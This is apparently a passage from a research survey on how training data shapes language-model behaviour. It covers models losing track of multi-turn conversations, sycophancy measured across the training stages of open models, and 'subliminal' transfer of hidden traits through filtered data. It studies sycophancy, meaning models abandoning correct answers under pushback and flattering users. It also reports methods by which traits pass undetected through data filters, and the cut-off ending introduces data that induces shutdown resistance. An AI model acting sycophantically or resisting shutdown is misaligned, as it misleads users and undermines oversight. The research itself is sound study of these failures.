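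The preference-tuning results are harder to attribute to multi-turn data. The uncut data and the one-turn version gave almost the same Absolute score, 38.7 and 38.6. The one-turn version raised the AlpacaEval score to 50.1, so the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance widened only because single-turn performance improved. Adding 20,000 conversations raised the Absolute score to 43.4 and the Self score to 44.2, but that set has no one-turn version for comparison.

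Preference tuning had a clear practical advantage because it left IFEval and MMLU scores almost unchanged. SFT on the 10,000 stacked conversations lowered IFEval by 4.6 points and MMLU by 5.3. The one-turn version did at least as much damage, so the multi-turn format wasn't the cause. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more than preference tuning on the quality of the teacher's replies. The SFT model may also have forgotten some of its earlier training, because it was trained on the new data after it had finished its original mixture, whereas in preference tuning 10,000 conversations made up less than 5% of the training data. A developer might avoid the loss by putting the conversations into the SFT mixture from the start.

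### Guessing before the user has finished

The requests in that test were self-contained. Real users often leave out details and supply them later, which seems to cause models much more trouble. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested this with 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics. Each instruction was split into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time.

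In one of the mathematics problems, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages can give his rate, his target and then the melting. A model that answers once it has the rate and the target will give three hours. It then has to abandon that answer when the melting is added, because losing eight snowballs an hour raises the time to five hours.

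GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces. The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once, and every model did worse on every task. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

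The models could often still complete the task, but much less reliably. The researchers took the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction as its best case, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. The best case fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. Reducing the randomness of the models' output helped only a little in conversation, though it made GPT-4o far more consistent on complete instructions. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models tested that way.

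Having several turns isn't harmful in itself. In a translation task where each message added two sentences, the same two models did no worse than when they received the whole document. They could translate each new sentence without revising what they had already written.

Early guessing appears to be a large part of the problem. On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first offered a solution in the first fifth of the exchange and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems that get early answers may also be harder. But the rules favored early guessing, since a model could keep trying until an answer was right.

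The earlier exchange still lowers performance after the user has supplied the missing details. In another experiment, the user ended the conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 on four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the pieces as a list with no earlier conversation. It had the same information in both cases, so the conversation itself must have lowered the score, probably because the model kept building on its own wrong attempts. Even the correct programs that models wrote in split conversations were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, perhaps because they still contained code from earlier guesses.

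Harder instructions can't explain why the conversations with long replies mentioned earlier scored lower, because the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same instruction. They suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. A conversation that has already gone wrong could also produce longer replies. If the researchers are right, though, the wordiness that models pick up from ChatGPT's replies or from judges' preferences would also hurt their performance in multi-turn conversation.

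The simulated user always supplied every detail eventually and never disputed a correct answer, so these results don't cover cases where models give in to pushback. All 15 models date from May 2025 or earlier, but *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop, which persisted when the models could draw on retrieved documents. The retrieval method that did best on complete questions declined the most when users revealed their questions piece by piece.

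### Where the guessing comes from

These experiments compare finished models, so they show the behaviour but not its cause. Single-turn data could easily teach it, because in datasets like Alpaca and FLAN a full answer normally follows the first message. A model trained on them has no examples in which the assistant asks for a missing detail and then uses the user's answer. But all 15 models had the problem, including those from companies that probably trained on large numbers of real conversations. Such conversations may not help much if the assistant in them was an older model that also guessed.

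Preference tuning may also cause models to guess early. A judge comparing two replies to the same message may prefer a complete guess to a question, because the question helps only in the next exchange. Chen, Wu and Leskovec write in *Found in Conversation* (2026) that training for such immediate rewards reinforces early guessing. One could check this by giving a model such as Olmo 3 instructions split across several messages after each training stage. If it guessed just as often after SFT as after preference tuning, the judges' preferences would be an unlikely explanation.

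*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues instead that models misread what users want when messages are vague. Adding a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the drop. This result also fits the other explanations, since explicit instructions would help a model that has a habit of guessing.

Chen and colleagues showed that further training can remove most of the problem. They split school mathematics problems in the same way and prepared a training reply for every turn. While details were missing, the reply put off answering or asked for a specific detail. The final reply was a correct solution that the model itself had produced when it received the whole problem in one message. They varied the wording of the earlier replies so that the model wouldn't just learn a stock phrase. After SFT on these conversations,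 models tended to put off answering too often, a problem much like over-refusal.

A second stage corrected this by using the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy received all the pieces in one message, while the student copy went through the conversation, including its own earlier replies. Training then brought the student's final answer closer to the teacher's by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y} D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_j, q_j)$$

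Here $Y$ is the set of tokens in the final answer, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token at position $j$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much the two differ and is zero when they are the same. Unlike ordinary SFT, which uses only the probability of the correct token, this compares all the probabilities at each position.

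The researchers report the share of the original gap that training closed,

$$R = \frac{P'_m - P_m}{P_s - P_m}$$

where $P_s$ is the original model's score when it gets everything in one message, $P_m$ is its score in conversation, and $P'_m$ is its score in conversation after training. If a model scores 80 with one message and 50 in conversation, and training raises the second figure to 74, it has closed 24 of the 30 points, or 80%. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap in mathematics. With a little further training, the models also recovered most of the gap in database queries and calls to software tools.

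The models wrote the solutions themselves, so they must already have been able to solve the problems. They lacked the habit of waiting for all the details. That doesn't prove that a shortage of conversations in the original data caused this, because the new training could equally have undone a habit learned from judges. The test also used the same kind of split problem as the training, in which every detail eventually arrives and waiting always helps, whereas some real users would rather have a reasonable guess straight away.

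### Making conversations out of single exchanges

Splitting an instruction is only one way to build conversations from single-turn data. The methods differ mainly in how much each message depends on the ones before it.

The easiest way to make multi-turn data from single-turn examples is to join unrelated ones. *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* picks examples at random and presents them as successive turns. The main aim was to save computation, because short examples otherwise need a lot of padding, but the method also taught the model to look at the right image when a conversation contained several. With text alone, the earlier exchanges don't help predict the next reply, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning to ignore them. Ignoring them might be useful when a user changes the subject, but training on unrelated turns can't teach a model to act on a correction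 or combine details from several messages.

The stacked conversations that Graf and colleagues built stay on one subject, but the user never reacts to the assistant, because GPT-4.1 wrote each user message independently. Developers can therefore replace the assistant's replies without disrupting the conversation. In other conversations, the user's next message may stop making sense after such a change, since it responded to the old reply. Because the original request comes last, any preferred and rejected replies already written for it also remain usable.

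In self-talk, the model playing the user reads each reply before it writes the next message. Graf and colleagues had it amend its instructions, ask for clarification or build on something the assistant had just told it. Such messages are closer to what real users write, but the conversations can drift off the subject. SFT on 10,000 stacked conversations gave a higher Absolute score than SFT on the same number of mixed ones, 24.1 against 20.7. However, the test favors stacking, because the researchers built its conversations in much the same way, with self-contained questions on related subjects. Self-talk might do better on a test that required the model to remember an amended instruction.

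In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) had a language model plan the whole conversation in advance. They defined nine kinds of interaction, each with a typical course. A problem-solving conversation, for example, moves from diagnosing the problem to improving the solution. Qwen2.5 72B first wrote all the user's messages for a scenario, then all the replies in a single pass. This produced about 15,000 conversations of about 15 messages each, counting both sides.

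The conversations are coherent because the model could see the user's later questions while writing the replies, but a real assistant won't have them. If a reply accounts for something the user has not yet mentioned, training on it teaches the new model to guess, and guessing hurt models in the experiments with split instructions.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models on this data and on similar numbers of conversations from four other datasets, including ShareGPT and UltraChat. On a ten-point scale for consistency, the planned data beat the best alternative by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each base model. On another benchmark, it had an advantage on single requests as well as in conversation. Qwen2.5 7B scored 8.38 in conversation and 8.07 on single requests after training on the planned data, compared with 8.12 and 7.86 for the next best dataset. Qwen2.5 72B also judged that benchmark,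 so it may have favored a model trained on its own output.

The researchers compared subsets of ShareGPT, which avoids the difference in teachers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on about 10,000 of the most consistent conversations, 10,000 of the least consistent and 10,000 chosen at random.

| ShareGPT conversations used | Single requests (out of 10) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
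| Most consistent | 8.04 | 8.03 |
| Random | 7.61 | 7.81 |
| Least consistent | 6.60 | 6.86 |

Training on the least consistent conversations made the model worse at everything, so they were probably poor training data in other ways too. The result is still a reason for caution about joining unrelated examples into conversations, because those conversations have no consistency.

Training on real conversations does not guarantee good multi-turn performance either. The same paper tested eight finished models on a task in which each message adds a requirement. Vicuna 7B, which was trained on ShareGPT, had the steepest decline, from 8.28 on the first message to 4.48 on the sixth. Its score recovered to 7.40 when a new task began in the same conversation, so conversation length was not the main difficulty. The growing number of requirements must account for some of the decline, and Vicuna's older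 base model may explain why its score fell further than the others.

Many new datasets still consist largely of short exchanges. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, November 2026) released 1.24 million conversations based on WildChat, UltraChat and a collection from Nvidia. Language models rewrote the user's messages in the style of an invented person and then wrote new replies. The pipeline kept the original sequence of requests, so if a new reply didn't lead naturally to the user's next message, the pipeline revised the reply up to twice.

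The wording of these conversations is largely new, but the order of the requests, and often their number, comes from the older data. The conversations average 1.93 user messages. About 46% have one, 15% have two and 39% have three. None has more than three, which suggests that the pipeline cut longer conversations short. A model trained only on this dataset would have no examples of a fourth user message.

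## Sycophancy traced through three open training pipelines

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or unhelpful. An assistant is sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer because the user objects, echoes the user's political opinions, or praises weak work. Agreeing with the user isn't sycophantic in itself, because the user may be right.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference tuning. People like replies that agree with them, so training on their choices makes an assistant more agreeable. If that were the whole explanation, the replies in a developer's SFT data would have little effect on how sycophantic the assistant becomes.

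### The evidence against preference tuning

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When the user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologized, and some changed the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

To find out whether people reward such behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's preference datasets using 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

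When a user stated a misconception, the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a preference model. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but they scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

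Reinforcement learning against that preference model increased some forms of sycophancy, but using the same preference model to pick the best of several replies reduced two of the three forms tested. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

More recent work has found that people's preference for agreement is weaker than the usual explanation suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three preference datasets and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome. The margins were often largest where the user was right, but when users made invalid claims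 about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points.

Model judges can also add some sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with judges whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Stressing these values raised unwarranted agreement by 2.95 points. The researchers chose them because they seemed likely to have that effect, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

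### Three models, stage by stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training. Few developers publish the intermediate models this requires. The researchers used SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, and Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from Ai2.

They ran three tests. In SycEval, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then insists on a particular wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is the share of challenges that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views before asking a question with two possible answers. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT consists mostly of requests for personal advice, some from people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. GPT-4o checks whether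 the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference tuning (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
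| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. In every case, the SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model.

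That percentage understates the importance of preference tuning, because the base models also scored well above zero. The lowest percentage, 92%, was for Tülu 3 on the opinion test. Its score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-tuned one. SFT contributed 12.7 of those points and preference tuning contributed 7.2, more than a third.

The advice test is the best evidence for blaming SFT, since all three models made their largest jump there. Part of the jump may only reflect the models learning to answer at all, because more than half of the base models' replies were incoherent and excluded from their scores. But SFT took the models far past ordinary human behaviour. People validated the user's feelings in 19% of replies to general requests for advice, while Olmo 3 did so in 84% after SFT.

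The averages also obscure changes in opposite directions. Preference tuning made Olmo 3 validate more of the Reddit posters judged to be in the wrong (88%, up from 74%) but accept the framing of fewer (71%, down from 88%). The test counts validation whether or not it was warranted, so a high score partly measures warmth.

The pushback results fit less well, because SFT lowered every model's score relative to its base. The prompt layout may partly explain this. Base models have no chat template, so Yang and colleagues put the label "Revised Answer:" before the model's second attempt, which strongly implies that the answer should change. The whole drop came from mathematics questions. On medical questions, SFT raised the rate of yielding from 66% to 86% in SmolLM3 and from 61% to 80% in Tülu 3, with little change in Olmo 3. Perhaps the many worked mathematics problems in the SFT data made the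 models more confident in their mathematical answers.

For SmolLM3, comparing SFT with the base model also leaves out the stage between them, extra training on reasoning. That training cut the model's pushback score to 24.5%, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%.

Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues don't explain the rise. Taken together, all training after SFT raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 8.2 points, twice the figure for preference tuning alone.

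### A large effect of preference tuning

Three months earlier, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) had reached a different conclusion about Olmo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study could answer, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after preference tuning. Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%.

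In SycEval, preference tuning had raised Olmo 3's rate by only 3.3 points. The objections may explain the difference, since SycEval's always name a wrong answer and the 11 used here never do. When six other objections did name one, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, which left almost no room for a rise, and 96.7% after preference tuning. Olmo 3's SycEval score was far lower, so lack of room can't fully explain the small increase there. A developer who tests only one kind of objection could miss a large effect.

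Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that wrote the preference data. Nearly half of Olmo 3's pairs set a preferred reply by Qwen3 32B against a rejected one by Qwen3 0.6B. On the same test, the larger Qwen model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. The researchers trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on replies from different pairs of teachers and used the quantity

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

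to predict how often each would give in. Here $s_C$ is the rate at which the teacher of the preferred replies gives in, and $s_R$ is the rate for the teacher of the rejected ones. This explained 76% of the variation. Training only on the original Qwen pairs produced a model that gave in more than a third of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies produced one that did so 0.6% of the time. The swap also damaged the model, whose accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 39%, compared with 58% for the unswapped version.

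Larger teachers often write better replies as well as giving in more, so quality might explain the correlation. Two of Ai2's older OLMo 2 models help separate the two explanations, because the smaller one gives in more often (46% against 27%). A student trained to prefer the smaller model's replies gave in 17.9% of the time, compared with 11.9% for one trained to prefer the larger model's. The gap is small, but it favors sycophancy over quality as the explanation.

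A language model used to grade the preference data labeled 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. People's fondness for flattery therefore can't explain these results. Preference tuning can make a model more sycophantic even when the preference data doesn't favor sycophantic replies.

Tülu 3's sycophancy rate probably fell because a GPT judge picked the preferred replies in its training data from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced this data with reply pairs from Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend choosing teacher models with similar levels of sycophancy or drawing replies from a large pool of models.

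### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to identify the data responsible by examining the models' activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Some concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, and the activations lie further along that direction when the concept is present.

To find a direction for sycophancy, the researchers took 450 questions from the opinion test. They ran each model on every question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and once by the letter of the answer that disagreed. They then averaged the differences:

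$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations at the answer letter in one layer, $p_i$ is the question, $c_i^{+}$ is the agreeing answer and $c_i^{-}$ is the disagreeing one. Both terms use the same question, so subtraction should cancel everything except the answer. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half the questions, which keeps the direction from just encoding a letter. Dividing $v$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat v$.

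To test whether this direction affects what the model writes, the researchers added a multiple of $\hat v$ to the activations while the model replied to 20 prompts in which the user sought approval. In one, the user planned to propose during the vows at a best friend's wedding. A language model graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The strongest intervention raised SmolLM3's average from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42, but Olmo 3's only from 27 to 28. Intervening at a different layer raised Olmo 3's average to 35. Adding random directions of the same size changed the averages by about 4 points or less.

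The score of a training example $x$ is its position along the direction:

$$s(x) = \left(\bar a(x) - \mu\right)\cdot\hat v$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the average of the activations over the tokens of the reply, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data scored for that model. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mu = (1, 2)$. A reply with average activations of (1.5, 2.5) would differ from the mean by 0.5 on each number and score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. A score of zero means that an example is typical of the training data, not that it is free of sycophancy.

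| Model | Four highest-scoring datasets, with average scores |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Summaries (0.092), OpenHermes 2.5 (0.068), rewriting (0.063), questions about tables (0.060) |
| Olmo 3 | Persona-based school maths (0.168), persona-based Python (0.164), OpenMathInstruct 2 (0.137), FLAN (0.122) |
| Tülu 3 | Persona-based school maths (0.072), OpenMathInstruct 2 (0.069), persona-based code (0.047), CoCoNot (0.045) |

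All twelve are SFT datasets. Averaged over whole stages, the SFT and preference data scored the same for SmolLM3. Preference data scored somewhat higher for Olmo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), and SFT data did for Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). But counting repeats, the models were trained on 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for Olmo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

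### Problems with the scores

Surprisingly, some datasets at the top of the ranking don't seem sycophantic. In a typical item from Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset, a farmer called Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and weighs his own herd. The reply sets out the calculation without flattery. In SmolLM3's highest-scoring dataset, a typical reply summarizes a message by saying that Michael is pleased with the progress and agrees to regular meetings. CoCoNot, which ranks fourth for Tülu 3, is meant to teach models when not to comply.

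Yang and colleagues observe that the high-scoring datasets tend to describe named people and use warm words such as "glad" and "fun". The scores may therefore reflect wording more than sycophancy. Subtraction should have kept the names in the test questions out of the direction, so it isn't clear why names would matter. The direction may partly represent agreement or approval in general, which would help explain the warm words. Pushing models strongly along it did make them answer "Agree" more often, even when the user's stated view called for "Disagree".

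FLAN's high score has a simpler explanation. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, replies of one or two tokens get extreme scores under this method because there are so few tokens to average. The direction also comes from single-letter answers, which FLAN's replies resemble. Olmo 3's developers also used FLAN as plain text in an earlier stage of training, and that version scored −0.032, below the average. Tülu 3's SFT data, also included there as plain text, scored −0.024. Layout and the choice of tokens to score evidently affect the scores a great deal, so the gap between pretraining text and chat data is weak evidence about sycophancy.

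The ranking for Tülu 3 is especially fragile. When the researchers repeated the scoring with the base model, the new order of the datasets had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the original, even though the Tülu 3 direction steers well. The Olmo 3 ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.91, but it came from a direction that hardly steers.

The exposure ratios weight one SFT example and one preference pair equally, but the effect of preference tuning depends on how much higher the preferred reply scores than the rejected one. On average, the preferred reply scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher in all three models, so preference tuning does push models along the direction. Small numbers of pairs can also have large effects. Blank and colleagues raised Olmo 3's rate of giving in from 12.5% to 31.1% with only 75,000 pairs.

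A high score may not even mean that training on the example changes the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that a reply can lie far along a direction and teach nothing if the model would already have written something similar. A better measure subtracts the activations for the model's own reply, $y'$, from those for the reply in the data, $y$:

$$\hat v\cdot\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

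Here $x$ is only the prompt. This takes longer because the model has to write a reply to every prompt.

The most convincing check is to remove the high-scoring data and retrain, which Yang and colleagues did not do. Kowal and colleagues did this with small datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as wrong medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally reduced the unwanted trait, including sycophancy, so directions can help find harmful data. Removal may not work when many examples each contribute a little to the trait. Blank and colleagues used a related method to remove up to 60,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and the retrained model was still about as sycophantic.

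For now, the scores are a reason to run an ablation on the persona-based data, but they aren't evidence that it made any model sycophantic. The stage-by-stage tests are much stronger evidence because they measure the models' behavior.

### Preference tuning one generation back

Even if SFT makes a model sycophantic, preference tuning could still be the original cause. Language models wrote many of the SFT replies for SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and most of those models had gone through preference tuning. A model trained on their replies could copy their agreeableness, just as it may copy the length of ChatGPT's replies. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility but say they can't test it, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training recipes.

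They did look at a dataset of human-written Reddit replies with votes from other people. The replies scored well below the models' SFT and preference data, but human writing differs from a model's in many ways, so the low scores mean little. The more popular reply in each pair scored higher only 52 to 53% of the time. This agrees with the small margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, but it doesn't show whether a sycophantic teacher passes on its habit.

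In one experiment, Blank and colleagues took Olmo 3 after SFT and gave it more SFT on the preferred replies, without the rejected ones. Its rate of giving in rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, nearly half the rise that preference tuning had caused. Copying finished assistants can therefore make a model more sycophantic. However, they didn't try the same amount of SFT on replies from a firmer teacher, so the extra training itself may have caused the increase. The student also gave in more often than its main teacher, Qwen3 32B.

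An older result suggests that SFT can make a model more sycophantic even without a preference-tuned teacher. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared Google's PaLM base models with versions fine-tuned on the FLAN collection. On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, the smallest fine-tuned model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model. Most of FLAN's replies come from benchmark answer keys, not from a preference-tuned assistant.

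Wei and colleagues suggest that the data didn't distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions, so a model that learned to follow everything in the prompt would follow both. If so, FLAN passed on this form of sycophancy because it lacked that distinction, much as single-turn data may weaken a model's ability to hold a conversation. This can't explain the warm validation in the advice test, since one-word answers have no warmth to copy. A preference-tuned teacher is a more likely source of that habit.

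Wei and colleagues used the same kind of academic data to reduce sycophancy. They turned items from 17 benchmarks into claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and trained the model to answer according to the truth alone. After a short round of this training, the models sided with users' opinions 4.7 to 10.0% less often. Leaving out claims the model couldn't judge was important, because the right answers to those would have seemed unrelated to the prompt. Even so, the smallest model began to agree with every false sum it was shown.

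A team could use Ai2's published models to test directly whether student models inherit the effects of a teacher's preference tuning. The two teachers could be Olmo 3 before and after preference tuning, which differ in little else but give in at very different rates on the multiple-choice test. The team could have both answer the same ordinary prompts, train copies of an older base model on each set of replies, and then challenge the students' correct answers. If the preference-tuned teacher's students gave in more often, they would have inherited the effect of preference tuning through SFT alone.

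## Traits that pass through training data without being visible in it

A developer can find most of the habits described so far, such as one-word answers, apologies and the name ChatGPT, by reading the old replies. Even a crude keyword filter catches many of them. Sycophancy was harder to find, and projecting datasets onto a sycophancy direction didn't settle where it came from. Experiments since 2025 have shown that training data can pass on a trait even when careful readers find no sign of it.

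### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, a teacher model has some trait, for example because its system prompt says that it loves owls. The teacher then does an unrelated task, such as continuing the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with up to ten more numbers, and replies with 654, 823, 571 and so on. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining prompts and replies, without the system prompt. Although the replies contain only numbers, the student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

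The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small adapter, similar to the added matrices in QLoRA. They chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, so typical training might pass on less.

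The researchers were surprised that the preference passed on even when training restricted how much the model could change, because such restrictions usually limit side effects. They suspect that restrictions favour simple adjustments, and that the simplest way to match the teacher's numbers is to become more like the teacher in general. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, but only with far more data. Neither condition is unusual, since many small developers train adapters and many legacy datasets are large.

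### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Consider a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, where the numbers it generates depend on $a + b$ and its preference for owls depends on $b$ alone. The teacher is identical to the student except that its $b$ is higher by 1, which also makes its sum higher by 1. The student could match the teacher's numbers by raising either weight by 1. Ordinary gradient descent raises both by 0.5, because both affect the numbers equally, so the student gains half of the teacher's extra preference for owls. If another student's preference for owls depended on a third weight, the same training would change only its numbers.

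The argument also works for larger models, as long as the teacher differs only slightly from the student. Let $d$ be the difference between their weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. With squared error, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

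$$d\cdot\eta J^{\top}Jd = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. There is no such guarantee for a student with different starting weights, because its outputs respond to its weights in a different way.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, but later work has found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models, which come in versions that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training text. They tried many combinations of training settings and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

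| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A trait can pass between models that don't share a base model, but sharing one makes a large difference. Closely related models fall somewhere in between. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two assistants from the same family, Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think, and reports that a direction for a trait in one model's activations helped to predict text that the other had written under the influence of that trait. This helped less with numbers than with ordinary text, and it did not help between models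 from different families.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's replies with random draws at those frequencies. In Pythia, these artificial sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, they produced only 5 to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter too. An auditor could detect the unusual frequencies by counting, but could not tell from them that the bias concerned an animal.

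### New answers to Alpaca's questions

Hidden transfer can also happen when a new teacher model answers old questions, which is more common in training assistants than using strings of numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered instructions from Alpaca. A student with the same base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was trained on the answers, and its accuracy at this task rose by 16.8 percentage points. In another version of the experiment, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A control student, trained on the ordinary model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%, about the same as before training.

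A student model from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting, however, raised its accuracy to 80.9%. This kind of transfer should therefore worry a company that trains a new assistant on replies from a closely related model more than it should worry Ai2, whose Olmo 3 models learned from DeepSeek and Qwen.

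Some preferences pass between model families through answers to Alpaca's questions. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, writes the answers. A keyword filter and a language model that knows the preference then remove any answer that hints at it. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and that people and language models could often identify it by reading them. Those traces probably explain why the preference could reach an unrelated model. A filter that checks answers one at a time can therefore leave a pattern that is noticeable across thousands of them.

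### Searching for data with side effects

Until recently, researchers had only a few dozen examples of harmless-looking data with unexpected effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a system to find thousands. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and talking like someone from the nineteenth century. For each, they looked for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that met three criteria:

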